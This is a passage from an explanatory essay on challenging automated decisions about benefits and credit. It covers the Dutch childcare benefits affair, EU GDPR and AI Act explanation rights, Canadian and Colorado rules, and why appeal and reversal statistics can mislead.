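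Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, often without knowing which document was missing. Some finally obtained their files, but officials had blacked out page after page. Independent review didn't help either, because for years the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. The court changed its position only in October 2019. An independent reviewer with full power to change a result will still repeat the error if the rule itself is wrong.

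In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Surveys show that Dutch people's trust in parliament fell sharply between 2020 and 2022. The affair may have contributed, but trust had been unusually high early in the pandemic, so nobody can say how much of the fall the affair caused. The families' experience gave them good reason to distrust the authority, but parents who distrust it may stop claiming benefits they are entitled to.

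In both countries, the burden of proof determined who lost out when evidence was missing. If neither side has the payslips, the citizen owes nothing when the agency has to prove the debt, but owes the money when the citizen has to disprove it. A faulty system does far more damage when the burden is on the citizen, because its mistakes stand unless somebody can refute them.

### European rights to an explanation and a review

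Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if the person consents or a contract requires it, but it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law can also authorise automated decisions, such as those about benefits, but it must include its own safeguards.

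The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A credit agency could say it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say an employee had looked at the application. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By analogy, Article 22 might still cover a decision signed by a caseworker who almost always follows the software, though the case concerned credit scores.

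The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came on 27 February 2025. A woman had applied for a phone contract, and an automated credit check rated her financially unreliable. The company that scored her refused to explain why, citing trade secrets. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, the court recognised a genuine right to an explanation, detailed enough for people to use their other rights. The company has to explain clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling people how the result would have changed if their data had been different could be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the competing interests.

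The carer in the example might do better with a simpler right, Article 16 of the GDPR, which lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected whether or not software made the decision. She could use it to correct her income figure, but she would have to know the figure first, and correcting it doesn't by itself reopen her claim.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions an organisation makes based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, which include systems used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. As AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, people who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a caseworker makes the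 final choice. But it doesn't include a right to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

On paper, people have been able to ask for an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, did not postpone that article. It did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and set out the duties of the organisations using them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, organisations don't have to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, because that duty is among the postponed rules.

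Even the right to ask may have little effect yet. The amended act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts nearly every system making decisions about people in December 2026, although the companies and agencies responsible for systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. No court has yet settled how these provisions fit together, and until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

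BEUC wants organisations to give explanations without being asked, and to justify any refusal within a short deadline. It also wants explanations to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain to a regulator. This would help with the first two steps of contesting a decision, but the regulator would examine whether the organisation broke the act rather than whether a claimant should get her rent.

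### Canada and Colorado

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and was revised in 2023 and 2025, applies to federal departments. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact on a scale from I to IV and publish the assessment. The department must then give notice that it is using automation, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge those decisions. At the two highest impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

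The requirement to give notice is stronger than what the EU's AI Act currently requires. However, the directive requires departments to tell people about existing appeals, not to create new ones. It also doesn't bind the provinces, which run most of the country's healthcare, social assistance and child protection, so many high-stakes local decisions fall outside it.

Colorado's broad 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The narrower replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). As of early December 2026, nobody in Colorado can rely on it yet. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 but apply only to certain businesses.

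The details of the Colorado law are still in dispute. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the final rules will appear only shortly before businesses have to follow them. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay, or a staged start for the most demanding duties, such as "meaningful human review". It also wants a narrower presumption about when software has materially influenced a decision, much the same question as in the SCHUFA case. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

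The draft kept the January date, but the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended altogether because the AI company xAI sued in April over the earlier law. If so, Coloradans may start 2027 with a right to human review that the state isn't enforcing.

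### Who appeals, and what review can miss

Rights that depend on individual complaints help few people. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), the American research organisation KFF examined private Medicare plans, which often require approval before they will pay for treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of these. Not all of the decisions involved AI. People also presumably appealed in the stronger cases, so the figures do not show that 80% of all refusals were mistakes. Still, it is unlikely that every patient with a good case appealed.

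The people with the most to lose from a decision may be the least able to appeal it. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and not knowing their legal rights can keep people from going to court, and that automated decisions often fall on people who are already vulnerable. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) studied people seeking land rights in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. These people faced serious barriers to contesting decisions and often depended on charity workers or lawyers for help that a better online form would not have replaced.

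Appeals can make a system's results more accurate but less equal. If a lawyer and a night-shift cleaner are equally affected by a wrong score, and only the lawyer appeals, the cleaner's score stays wrong. An agency that learns about its software from appeals will also be quicker to fix the errors that affect people who are confident enough to appeal.

Review can also become a formality. A reviewer with 60 files to clear by Friday will be tempted to confirm most of the decisions, particularly after seeing the software's answer, for the same reasons that frontline workers struggle to correct it. An agency could choose reviewers who weren't involved in the first decision, show them the claimant's evidence before the score, and stop judging them by how many files they close.

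When few people appeal, an agency can review decisions without waiting for people to appeal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and all of them win, the agency corrects 20 mistakes. If a second officer instead examines all 1,000 refusals and catches half the mistakes, the agency corrects 100, including some affecting people who would never have appealed. But this takes 1,000 reviews, and the officer may not have the evidence that would reveal the other 100 mistakes, such as payslips that a carer keeps at home.

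The agency could get some of that evidence by asking before it decides. A message saying "Our records show that you earn $3,600 a month. Is that right?" would take the carer a minute to answer. Robodebt also asked people to check their income, so the question alone is not a safeguard. The agency would have to investigate further if the carer didn't reply, and remain responsible for proving its figure.

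Collective complaints suit errors with a common cause. If the carer's union showed that the software double-counted everyone whose employer had changed payroll companies, one correction could fix hundreds of claims, and none of those workers would need to understand the software. The Australian class action secured refunds on a larger scale than separate tribunal victories had, but the court didn't approve the settlement until about six years after the scheme began. A collective complaint is also less useful to a family when a caseworker's tool left out something particular to their situation.

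Agencies could also publish how often reviewers reverse their decisions, which would help outsiders judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. But the figure is easy to misread on its own. In the example of 1,000 refusals, suppose 20 people whom the agency had rightly refused also appeal and lose. The agency reverses 20 of 40 decisions, a rate of 50%, although only 20% of its refusals were wrong. If it then makes the form so difficult that half of each group gives up, it reverses 10 of 20. The published rate is still 50%, but uncorrected mistakes have risen from 180 to 190.

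An agency would have to publish both the number of appeals and the reversal rate, and check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the checkers had good evidence, a sample of 100 would turn up about 20 mistakes, implying roughly 200 in all. The agency should also publish what it changed in the software after losing an appeal. Australia's welfare department could have accurately reported its tribunal losses every year while continuing to issue debts based on averaged income.
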